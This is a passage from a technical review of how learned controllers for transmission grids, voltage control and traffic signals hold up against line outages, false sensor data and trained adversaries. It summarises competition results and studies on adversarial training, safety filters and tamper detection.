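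A calculation that keeps this link can prove a much stronger result. If the disturbance $w$ is never larger than 1, it moves the state by at most 0.15 per step. A state within ±0.41 then stays within $0.63 \times 0.41 + 0.15 \approx 0.41$, so it never leaves that range, however long the system runs. For more complicated systems, a barrier function can describe a set that the state never leaves. The function is positive inside the set and negative outside it, and the proof shows that no permitted disturbance can push the state out. Designers often train a second neural network as the barrier function, but then they have to verify that network too.

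Marzari and colleagues report that the bounds get looser as the number of steps grows, and that splitting the sets to tighten them takes a lot of computation. Proofs over many steps have no standard benchmarks, so run times are hard to compare. Most tools also assume a policy without memory. Memory makes a controller harder to verify because the proof has to cover every internal state that past observations could have produced.

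A reachability proof needs equations for the system as well as the controller, and it covers only the behavior those equations describe. If a real generator responds more slowly than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Checks while the controller is running

A check during operation responds to the current situation, so it can sometimes catch a problem that the specification left out, but it also depends on its own assumptions.

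| Check | Assumption | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the action first | The simulator matches the grid and starts from its true state | It approves an action that overloads a line |
| Safety filter | The designers know the limits and how each action affects them | It passes a harmful action or blocks a useful one |
| False-data detection | The attacker can't make all the evidence agree | Consistent false data passes, or a real emergency looks false |
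| Fallback | The backup has sound data, working controls and enough time | It repeats the error or takes over too late |

A controller can simulate each action before taking it, as the hand-designed controller in the 2026 grid competition did. This check can fail when a sensor is wrong. Suppose a line is at 105 percent loading, its sensor reports 80, and the controller proposes an action that adds 10 points. The simulator predicts 90, so the action passes the check, and the real line goes to 115. The team can repeat the simulation from every state within the permitted sensor error, but an error of 25 points may well exceed that limit. The model can also be wrong when the sensors are right, as Montenegro's model of the Albania–Greece line was in June 2024. The check is particularly weak if it uses the simulator that the controller trained in, because the controller may have learned to exploit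 that simulator's errors.

**Safety filters.** A filter, also called a shield, replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. One common design uses a barrier function $h$ and requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

Let $h$ be 1 minus a line's loading and $\eta = 0.5$, so each step can use up at most half of the remaining margin. If the loading is 0.90, the next loading can be at most 0.95. If the policy orders 50 extra megawatts from a generator, which would add 0.08, the filter cuts the order to 31 megawatts. But if the sensor reads 0.90 when the true loading is 0.97, the reduced order takes the line to 1.02. A filter that allows for sensor errors of up to 0.05 would treat the reading of 0.90 as 0.95 and permit only 16 megawatts. This is safer but gives up useful output whenever the sensor is accurate.

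Schott and colleagues observe that such methods need uncertainties that are known and easy to measure, and solutions that designers can write down in advance. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states and actions. An attacker can also use a filter to harm the grid, for example by reporting an overload on a healthy line so that the filter blocks a useful action. When the filter replaces an action, it can lead to states that may not have appeared in the policy's training, so the team needs to test the policy and the filter together.

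An attacker who falsifies enough meter readings, and keeps them consistent with one another, can pass the residual test described earlier. Comparing each reading with a forecast adds a second check, but the forecast is least reliable just after a line is lost.

At each step, the software could use bound propagation to test whether any reading within the permitted error would change the action, without having to determine whether the data is false. If the action could change, the software could pass the decision to a more cautious controller. The reduced networks that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested took seconds to check, which would fit within a five-minute step. A policy for a large grid would probably take longer.

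A conventional controller used as a backup may make the same mistake as the learned controller if it reads the same false sensors, so it needs at least some independent measurements. It also has to take over the grid in whatever configuration the learned controller leaves it. To check that it can, a team can simulate a handover after each proposed action and reject the action if the backup couldn't keep the grid running.

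Human operators can notice things that no designer anticipated, but they need time, and they had almost none in the final stages of the June 2024 and April 2025 blackouts.

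## Transmission grids that lose power lines

Most public evidence on learned grid controllers comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which RTE and its partners held every year from 2019 to 2023. The AI4RealNet research project held another in 2026, announced in its *AI Competitions*. Line outages are the danger entrants have faced most often.

### The competitions and their scores

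The late-2020 competition was the first with an adversary. It attracted over 300 participants, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). In the robustness track, the adversary described earlier disconnected one of ten lines each day. A second track changed the share of renewable energy between training and testing. The organisers tested each controller on 24 simulated weeks that its designers had not seen, two from each month.

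A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that does nothing, and 80 for keeping the grid running all week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing energy losses, but none did, so 80 was the practical maximum. The Chinese technology company Baidu won the robustness track with 59.3, ahead of Huawei with 46.9 and State Grid of China with 44.6. There were nine weeks out of 24 that none of the leading controllers completed, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is highest.

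The winners combined learning with simulation, and the top ten entries in both tracks all simulated an action's effect before taking it. The grid offered more than 70,000 switching actions, and every team cut its list to 1,000 or fewer. Huawei's team first built a controller that searched 200 actions by simulation, which scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further training by reinforcement learning raised that to nearly 50. Baidu's team gained about 10 points late in the contest by randomly changing its network's parameters and keeping the versions that survived longest.

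Two entries that used no learning also did well by trying a short list of switching actions in the simulator and picking a good one. One came fifth in the robustness track, which included the adversary, with a score of 41.4. The other came second in the renewables track with 49.3, behind Baidu's 51.1. Learning therefore made a much bigger difference in the robustness track, although Baidu's computing resources may explain some of its lead.

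### The same controllers with and without an adversary

RTE had held another competition earlier in 2020 that differed from the later one mainly in having no adversary. Omnes and colleagues ran controllers from each competition in both.

| Controller | Entered the contest with | Score without adversary | Score with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Adversary | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei | Adversary | 64.0 | 52.4 |
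| State Grid of China | Adversary | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | No adversary | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Only reconnects lines | Untrained baseline | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The three controllers from the contest with an adversary did better in both settings, so preparing for outages did not obviously worsen normal operation. But State Grid's controller had the best score without an adversary and scored 29 points lower with one, so a high score without an adversary was again a poor predictor of performance under attack. The drops are probably somewhat larger than they look, because a score of 0 always means doing as well as a controller that does nothing, and that controller also does worse when lines go out.

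Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong controller from the contest without an adversary. A different team trained it with a different method, and either difference could explain much of the gap. Isolating the effect of the adversary requires training the same controller with and without one.

### Preparing for a loss and recovering from one

A controller can survive an outage because it had already arranged the grid safely or because it reacted well afterwards. The competition score does not distinguish the two. Omnes and colleagues therefore built a measure of preparation from the N-1 criterion. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines. They gave a line $S = 1$ if its loss caused no overload and $S = 0$ if it did, then sorted the results from worst to best and calculated

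$$R_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, S_{(j),t}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)$$

$\lambda$ is chosen so that the worst 20 percent of lines carry 95 percent of the weight. With ten lines, this makes each weight about 22 percent of the one before it. If losing one line would cause an overload, the measure falls to 22 percent of its maximum. With two such lines, it falls to 5 percent. The measure is therefore close to a worst-case one, but it still distinguishes a grid with one weak line from a grid with two.

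Baidu's controller had the highest average throughout the week. For each of the ten lines, its grid was also less likely to overload than the grid of the baseline that only reconnects lines. Surprisingly, Huawei's controller was hardly better than the same baseline on this measure, except on some nights, even though it had scored 52 to the baseline's 11 in the competition with the adversary.

Omnes and colleagues suspect that Huawei's controller relied on correcting problems after they appeared. Their measure doesn't count such corrections, because it checks for overloads before the controller can respond. In the competition, a controller had about two steps to relieve an overloaded line, so it could let the grid become vulnerable every afternoon and still score well. I think an operator should prefer a grid prepared in advance, because correcting a problem takes accurate measurements, working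 switches and time, and time ran out in the June 2024 blackout.

### An adversary that learned which lines to cut

The competition's adversary chose which lines to cut partly at random. Pan and colleagues instead trained an adversary with PPO, rewarding it for reducing the controller's reward and letting it cut a line every 50 steps. They tested it on the winning controllers from both 2020 competitions. Each test lasted up to 864 steps (three days), and the table shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

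| Controller | No adversary | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, winner without an adversary | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| Baidu, winner with an adversary | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

The two rows come from different test environments, so they cannot be used to rank the controllers. Baidu's controller had beaten the competition's adversary and never failed without attacks, but the learned adversary, which was better, caused a blackout within about 35 minutes. The controller lasted longest against the adversary that favours loaded lines, which is modelled on the competition's, so it may have learned that adversary's attack patterns. The attacks were also much more frequent than the competition's one per day, which probably explains much of the damage from random cuts.

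Pan and colleagues next tested whether an adversary trained against one controller could defeat another. The test included the third-place entry from the earlier competition, by a team called Nanyang, and a basic learned controller supplied with the simulator. They attacked each controller three times and kept the lowest score.

| Adversary trained against | Steps survived by KAIST | By Nanyang | By the basic controller |
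|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Basic controller | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against KAIST's controller did more harm to Nanyang's controller than the one trained against Nanyang's controller did. Pan and colleagues conclude that the first adversary had learned which lines are critical to the grid, rather than the quirks of one controller, and that hiding a controller's code is a weak defence. The result also means that training against Nanyang's controller fell well short of finding the worst attack on it.

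### Training against the learned adversary

Pan and colleagues then trained KAIST's controller for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without attacks, because training against the adversary from the start had been difficult. They then trained it for another 100 epochs against a frozen adversary. They repeated this process with three kinds of adversary.

| Adversary in training | Steps with no attack | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
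|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary raised the controller's survival time under that adversary's attacks from about four hours to 28. It also improved performance without attacks, where the controller completed all ten test scenarios. Training against random line cuts helped the controller withstand random cuts but did not help at all against the learned adversary.

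On average, the hardened controller still failed well before the end of three days. Its reward under the learned attack rose from −77 to −39, on a scale where 0 is the score for doing nothing on a grid that isn't attacked. A controller with a negative score could therefore still have done better than inaction under the same attacks, but Pan and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Pan and colleagues also do not say whether the undefended controller got the 100 extra epochs of training that the others had. Extra training might explain some of the improvement, including the better nominal result. The two controllers trained against random cuts make a fairer comparison because they also had the extra epochs. They survived 24 and 39 steps against the learned adversary, compared with 333 for the controller trained against it, so the choice of training adversary clearly mattered.

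The tests also appear to have used the kind of learned adversary that the controller trained against, not a new one trained to defeat the hardened controller. The improvement against both random adversaries suggests that the controller learned something general about outages. But a new adversary might well have cut the 333 steps considerably, since new attackers defeated the hardened Go programs.

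### Several losses at once

A grid with 186 lines can lose one line in 186 ways, two in 17,205 ways and three in more than a million ways. A controller can simulate the single losses, but checking every larger combination soon takes too long. Learning could help because the search for dangerous combinations can happen during training.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues train a controller for simultaneous attacks on up to four generators, not lines. Their "tri-level" method works through three problems:

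1. Find the cheapest dispatch $x^*$ for a healthy grid.
2. Find the attack $y^*$ that does the most damage to that dispatch, through higher costs, overloaded lines and bad voltages.
3. Train a policy to charge and discharge batteries so that the attacked grid returns to its limits at low cost.

They tested the policy on simulated grids with 30 and 57 buses. It met every operating limit in 500 test scenarios. Its cost differed from that of a conventional optimisation by an average of 5.2 percent on the smaller grid and 2.0 percent on the larger one. Each decision took 0.21 milliseconds, which they report is 817 times faster than solving the third problem directly.

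The attack in step 2 is the worst one before the batteries respond, but it may not be the worst afterwards. An attacker who anticipated the response might choose generators whose loss the batteries cannot easily cover. The test also favors the defender, because every generator that the adversary could attack had a battery beside it, and each battery held 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run at 80 megawatts for 12 hours. The results are evidence that a policy can learn a fast response when the right equipment is in place, but they provide little evidence about a grid that loses several lines and where switching and redispatch are the only available responses.

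Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did test multiple line losses. They trained one policy for ordinary conditions and another for emergencies. The emergency policy takes over whenever the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{critical}}(s_t) & \text{if } \max_i \rho_i > \rho_{\text{threshold}} \\ \pi_{\text{general}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

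The controller uses several policies, so each can specialise. It was tested on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, with demand raised by 25 percent. The tests began by removing one to five lines, covering every possible combination, and an adversary then kept attacking. On a survival measure that apparently runs to 100, the controller averaged 95.1 after one initial loss and 99.1 after five. Doing nothing averaged 70.2 after one loss and 0.9 after five.

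I put little weight on these figures. The controller did better after losing five lines than after losing one, which is strange. Several substations on this standard test grid have only two lines, and losing five random lines cuts off any given one of these substations about 5 percent of the time, so an average of 99 is hard to explain unless the controller could reconnect lines immediately. The adversary's rule, as written, is also puzzling because it disconnects every line whenever none is heavily loaded, and no controller could survive that. The study compares the controller only with doing nothing, so it doesn't show whether two policies are better than one.

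### The 2026 challenge

The AI4RealNet challenge used a grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. Operating cost, including the cost of blackouts, made up 80 percent of the score, and use of the available renewable energy made up the other 20 percent. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the hand-designed controller discussed earlier, which relies on optimisation and simulation.

When the grid is comfortable, their controller undoes old interventions and moves generators back towards their cheapest output. As loading rises, it solves an optimisation problem to adjust generators, renewable output and storage. If the forecast shows a severe overload, it also considers switching actions, mostly from a library of 907 arrangements at 40 substations. It simulates each candidate for ten minutes and gives each simulated state a cost:

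$$\Psi = -\sum_{\ell} [1-\rho_\ell]_+^2 + 200 \sum_{\ell} \left(1 + 3\,\frac{\min(\kappa_\ell, 3)}{3}\right)[\rho_\ell - 1]_+^2$$

Here $\rho_\ell$ is the loading of line $\ell$, $\kappa_\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps it has been overloaded, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A line at 110 percent adds 4 to the cost in its first overloaded step and 8 in its third, when it is about to disconnect. A line at 50 percent subtracts only 0.25. The controller therefore prioritizes overloads, especially urgent ones, and considers spare capacity mainly when choosing between safe actions. It combines actions from different regions only if simulating them together gives a lower cost.

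The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test and scored 64.4. In an earlier validation round, it completed 184 of 208 but scored higher, at 72.9. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found out why the score fell when the controller completed more weeks. Because the controller kept certain lines open to stop attacks from starting, its 91 percent completion rate is mainly evidence of how well it manages congestion.

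Removing one component at a time showed which parts mattered. These runs covered 764 other simulated weeks:

| Controller | Weeks completed |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without its own dispatch optimisation | 682 |
| Without the longer simulation used in emergencies | 688 |
| Without RTE's open-source optimiser | 631 |
| RTE's optimiser alone | 70 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |

RTE's optimiser was the most valuable of these components, but on its own it did worse than doing nothing. Most of its failures came from generator changes that the simulator could not carry out. The full controller used the optimiser's proposals only if they first passed a check in simulation.

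Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learning in three roles. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. The best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written cost function. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They also trained models to predict whether the grid would survive outages 40 to 200 steps ahead. Given one action that led to survival and one that didn't, these models ranked the pair correctly only 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team notes that these results apply only to the models it tested.

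The controller was among the five top-ranked entries. On the validation leaderboard it used 17,384 seconds of computing time, while the other four used between 6,744 and 57,763. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not name those entries or describe their methods, so their paper doesn't show whether a learned controller did better.

### Search in the style of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. A controller of this type won one of the 2022 grid competitions. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang examined which parts of the approach matter.

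Their controller starts a search when a line passes a loading threshold, 98 percent in the basic version. From each simulated state $s$, the search next tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average reward, $P$ is the probability the network assigns it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried two actions. It has tried the first 40 times, with $Q = 0.8$ and $P = 0.2$, and the second 5 times, with $Q = 0.7$ and $P = 0.5$. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.26, so the search explores the second action further. The network then learns to choose the action that led to the longest survival.

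On a grid with 14 substations, over simulated months of 8,064 steps, the controllers survived for these shares of the time:

| Controller | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO with redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO with switching | 40.3% |
| PPO with a staged curriculum | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 92.8% |
| The same search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

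The last result is the best in the study, but it took about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best PPO controller. When Zetto and colleagues removed the network's guidance from the search, the controller survived for 7,220 steps, nearly as many as the 7,250 with guidance from a network and a hand-written rule, and it needed less training. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

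This agrees with the 2026 challenge result, although the unguided version still trained a network to imitate the search. Zetto and colleagues describe no adversary in these tests, and the grid is very small, so the 98 percent figure can't be compared with survival under attack.

### Is learning worth it?

Speed, the usual argument for learning, matters much less for a controller that acts only every five minutes. A trained network answers almost at once, while an optimiser has to solve each problem as it arises. But Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and its slowest took 10.2 seconds. In Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' comparison, even the slower method, at 817 times 0.21 milliseconds, took less than a fifth of a second.

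Speed matters more when preparing for line losses, because keeping a grid N-1 secure requires a controller to check every possible loss for every action it might take. Omnes and colleagues argue that operators can no longer simulate every loss at the 15-minute resolution they now need, and that adversarial training does this work before the controller goes into service. Baidu's controller is the best evidence for this, since it kept its grid better prepared without simulating every loss as it ran. A weakness of the 2026 controller is that its simulations leave out unannounced outages. Learning could in principle fill that gap, but the team's attempt to predict survival after later outages barely beat guessing.

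The second argument is that a grid has too many possible actions to search. Learning helped the leading 2020 teams choose among them, but those teams had already cut the list to 1,000 actions or fewer. The 2026 controller handled a larger grid using a library and some calculations. Real grids are larger still, and several control centres may share one. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for that case, in which several learning controllers operate one grid.

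On this evidence, a team should build the optimisation-and-simulation controller first and add a learned part only if it improves results against the same outages. The safest learned part to start with is one that proposes actions, because the controller can still simulate each proposal and reject the bad ones. None of these studies tests whether an adversarially trained policy prepares a large grid for unannounced losses better than an optimiser with the same computing time. Evidence that it does would strengthen the case for more learning.

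### What grid operators use

There appears to be no public record of a learned controller switching lines on a real transmission grid by itself. RTE has instead been aiming for an assistant that communicates with operators and leaves them in control. In the presentation *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, Marot (2022), RTE's lead AI scientist, said that learned controllers would not be deployed autonomously and that operators would not trust them.

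The 2021 competition tested part of that role. A controller had to warn the operator when it was likely to fail and identify which area of the grid was in trouble. A limited alarm budget kept it from warning all the time. The alarms counted for 30 percent of the score. In one difficult January week, one of the two best controllers ran for 1,997 of 2,016 steps and earned 43 points for its alarms. The other failed at step 790 and received −200, the lowest possible alarm score.

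Of the work in these sources, planning software comes closest to practical use. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes a tool that the company was developing with the Dutch operator TenneT. It computes next-day switching plans for human operators to use. Artelys had entered a learned controller in the 2023 competition, but the planning tool may not use one. In September 2026, Swissgrid (2026) announced that eight European operators, including RTE and TenneT, were inviting proposals in areas such as power-flow control. Selected providers would test their solutions in proof-of-concept projects.

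## Voltage control and traffic signals

A learned controller on a transmission grid mostly has to cope with lost lines. On local power networks and at road junctions, bad measurements are more often the problem, partly because the data may come from equipment that customers or drivers own. Many actions are also continuous, such as how much power an inverter should absorb. The state-adversarial model, in which the controller acts on false readings, therefore suits these settings better than a list of outages.

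### Keeping voltage within limits

A distribution feeder carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Its voltage should normally stay within 5 percent of the nominal value, or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Heavy demand lowers the voltage, and solar panels raise it.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller to set four kinds of equipment once an hour:

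- Tap changers adjust a transformer's voltage in steps of 0.625 percent.
- Capacitor banks switch on to supply reactive power, which raises the voltage.
- Smart inverters, which connect solar panels to the feeder, can supply or absorb reactive power.
- Batteries charge or discharge.

An inverter has a total capacity $S$, and the active power $P$ from the panels uses part of it. The most reactive power it can supply or absorb is

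$$Q_{\max} = \sqrt{S^2 - P^2}$$

A 10-kilovolt-ampere inverter has 6 kilovars available when the panels produce 8 kilowatts, but none when they produce 10. The inverter is therefore least able to hold the voltage down when the sun is strongest.

The reward penalizes voltages outside the limits, operating the equipment, and power lost in the wires. Real inverter and battery settings are continuous, but the controller chooses among 21 levels for each inverter and 33 for each battery. This lets it use a double deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each available action.

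### Training against false voltage readings

The adversary knows the controller's parameters and can change every voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage. The largest change equals the full width of the permitted band. Suppose the true voltage is 1.04 and the adversary reports 0.94. Two tap steps would bring the reported voltage back within limits but push the true voltage to 1.0525, which is too high.

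Training works as follows:

1. The controller trains without attacks for 1,000 of its 9,000 episodes.
2. After that, the program attacks with a probability of 0.5. It makes 20 small changes to the readings, each intended to push the controller towards the action with the lowest estimated value.
3. The program stores the false readings as the next state $s'_{\text{adv}}$, and the network learns from the target

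$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\Big(s'_{\text{adv}},\; \arg\max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{adv}}, a')\Big)$$

One copy of the network chooses the next action, and a slowly updated copy, $Q_{\text{target}}$, estimates that action's value. The 20-step attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Chung and Zhang also trained a controller against a simpler attack that makes one large change.

The tests used a single simulated feeder, the standard IEEE 123-bus network, with 20 solar installations. They covered 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions, with load profiles that were not used to train the controllers.

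| Attack in training | Attack in test | Reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| None | One-step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| None | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step | None | −6.88 | Not reported |
| One-step | One-step | −9.43 | 0 |
| One-step | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | None | −6.73 | Not reported |
| PGD | One-step | −9.16 | 0 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

Training against PGD removed all the violations and slightly improved the reward when there was no attack. The one-step attack lowered the ordinary controller's reward more than PGD did but caused far fewer violations, so ranking the two attacks by reward alone would have given the wrong order for safety. Power losses count towards the reward, but the study does not report them separately.

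The ordinary controller is a weak baseline. It allowed 650 violations even when its readings were accurate, and Chung and Zhang note that it learned more slowly than the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better general training, but not all of it, because the PGD attack lowered the ordinary controller's reward by 12.9 points and the PGD-trained controller's by only 1.8.

The main test used the same attack and settings as training. The PGD-trained controller faced only one other attack, a simpler one-step version of PGD. The tests did not include a new adversary trained against the finished controller, although in the robot studies such adversaries often found weaknesses that gradient attacks missed.

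The study also does not compare the trained controller with a conventional one. A fixed daily schedule that ignores the voltage readings would be an especially useful comparison. The adversary can make any voltage within the permitted band look like any other, so the readings are of little use under attack, and a good schedule might do almost as well as the trained controller.

### Probing for tampering in a virtual power plant

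A virtual power plant is a large group of small generators and batteries that a company runs as one. The company often has no map of the feeder, so it can't calculate what each voltage should be and compare that with the reading. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect tampering without a map.

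The company makes small, secret changes to the output of some units and looks for their effect on the voltage at others. For small changes, the expected effect is roughly

$$\Delta V = x_p\, \Delta P + x_q\, \Delta Q + e$$

Here $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the secret changes in active and reactive power, and $e$ is noise. The company estimates $x_p$ and $x_q$ from earlier measurements taken when there was no attack. If a battery raises its output and a neighbour's reported voltage doesn't respond, somebody may have falsified or blocked the reading, or overridden the command to the battery.

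Unlike in the voltage study, reinforcement learning here chooses the size of the secret changes, which have to be large enough to detect but small enough not to disturb the feeder. A game-theoretic model guides this choice by estimating what kind of attacker is present and how that attacker would respond. The attacker can vary how aggressive and stealthy the attack is, when it starts and how abruptly it builds up.

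The tests used simulated feeders with 13 and 123 buses. Each run mixed three types of attack, and the defender had to identify the type. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the three types that penalizes both missed attacks and wrong labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.33 if the types were equally common. TD3 and PPO are both standard learning algorithms.

| Method | 13 buses, adaptive attacker | 13 buses, adaptive attacker and new layout | 123 buses, adaptive attacker | 123 buses, adaptive attacker and new layout |
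|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with game model | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| PPO with game model | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.632 |
| Random secret changes | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.517 |

For the new layout, Algikar and colleagues opened one connection and closed another after the defender finished training. The best method's score did not fall on either feeder. This is encouraging, but the layout change was small, and they warn that a major reconfiguration could invalidate the estimates of $x_p$ and $x_q$ until the company measures them again.

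The evidence for the game model is weaker. In these tests it helped TD3 but lowered PPO's average score in every column, although Algikar and colleagues conclude that it consistently improved on reinforcement learning alone. The standard deviations over ten runs range from 0.07 to 0.26, so many of the differences could be due to chance. On the smaller feeder, random changes did nearly as well as the best method.

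The adaptive attacker was also fairly limited. Its settings changed between episodes, but nobody trained it to defeat the finished detector. On the larger feeder, the best method scored 0.717 on the new layout with and without the adaptive attacker, and the standard deviations matched to three decimals, so the adaptation seems to have made no difference in those runs. Algikar and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: an attacker who tries to cancel the secret signal, and one who coordinates several units.

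**Frequency control.** A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and smart inverters can respond by changing their output in proportion to the deviation. In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues (2024) trained a program to find false data that would mislead these inverters, and found attacks that could have catastrophic effects. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) trains a detector for attacks by an adversary that has remote access to every inverter and can change how strongly one responds. Neither study trains a controller to hold the frequency steady under false data.

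### Traffic signals with faulty detectors

A traffic-signal controller typically reads the number of waiting vehicles in each lane and chooses which movements get a green light next. Road detectors often fail. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest were missing 29 percent of their measurements on average.

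*Sim2Signal* is a benchmark that trains controllers in one traffic simulator and tests them in another, which stands in for the real world. It covers ten road networks from five places. The table shows average travel times in seconds when random noise with a standard deviation of 5 affects the detector readings. The fault-trained controllers encountered random combinations of noise, dead detectors and short detection ranges during training. MaxPressure is a conventional rule that gives a green light to the movement with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. The fixed-time plan uses no detectors.

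| Network | Learned, no noise | Learned, noise | Fault-trained, noise | MaxPressure, noise | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 1,107 | 142 | 130 | 183 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 55 | 56 | 56 | 68 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 36 | 40 | 95 | 46 | 54 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 511 | 706 | 378 | 559 |

Fault training greatly improved the controller in Bullhead City but made it much worse in Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, so a method that works at one junction may not work at another. The comparison slightly favors fault training because its scores come from the best five versions saved during training. Each result comes from a single training run.

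Short detection ranges could be just as harmful. At a junction in Tempe, Arizona, travel time rose from 151 to 900 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 10 metres before the stop line. Fault training reduced it to 160 seconds, compared with 198 under the fixed-time plan.

Al Rafi and colleagues also simulated dead detectors, which reported zero vehicles for a whole hour. Depending on the test, each detector had a 5, 20, 50 or 70 percent chance of being dead. Dead detectors did less damage at the median than noise or short ranges, but the countermeasures tended to increase the damage, and even the best one for a given case often did worse than using none.

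Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They found that a controller at a single junction could learn to withstand dead detectors if it trained with them. In one of their scenarios, a working detector had a 0.1 percent chance of failing at each step and a failed one had a 0.5 percent chance of recovering. Each detector was therefore dead about a sixth of the time, and each failure lasted 200 steps on average. The results of the two studies may differ because *Sim2Signal* mixed dead detectors with two other faults in every training episode, so its controllers never trained on dead detectors alone.

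Across the sensing faults in *Sim2Signal*, the method with the smallest median loss estimated the true readings and passed them to the controller. Methods meant to make the controller ignore the errors did worse. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) similarly estimates the traffic at junctions that have no detectors, and reports better results than conventional control. *MDRC* (2026) also rebuilds traffic data, but only after another system has flagged it as suspect, so it depends on that system to detect the problem.

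The fault model should specify both how many detectors are faulty and how many vehicles each one misses. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that the share of vehicles missed in an affected lane mattered much more than the share of lanes affected. Its controller, which also received data from connected vehicles, lost less performance than one that relied only on queue data from detectors.

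### Vehicles that don't exist

Some proposed controllers count vehicles from the radio messages they send. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated an attacker who adds false vehicles to the reports from one road into a Cologne junction. The attacker can't hide real vehicles or alter the reports from other roads. The perturbation set is therefore one-sided:

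$$B(o) = \{\, o + \delta \;:\; 0 \le \delta_\ell \le \epsilon \text{ for each queue } \ell \text{ on one road, and } \delta = 0 \text{ elsewhere} \,\}$$

The controller decides every 10 seconds. These are the average waiting times in seconds over eight simulated runs:

| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random false counts | 9.8 | 16.2 |
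| Attack built with an imitation of the controller | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Always reports the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the maximum did at least as much harm as one who had trained an imitation of it. In a separate test with ten false vehicles per lane, full access to the controller's parameters raised the wait only slightly, from 16.4 seconds with the imitation to 17.0. When the researchers let an attacker with full access change any reading in either direction, the wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

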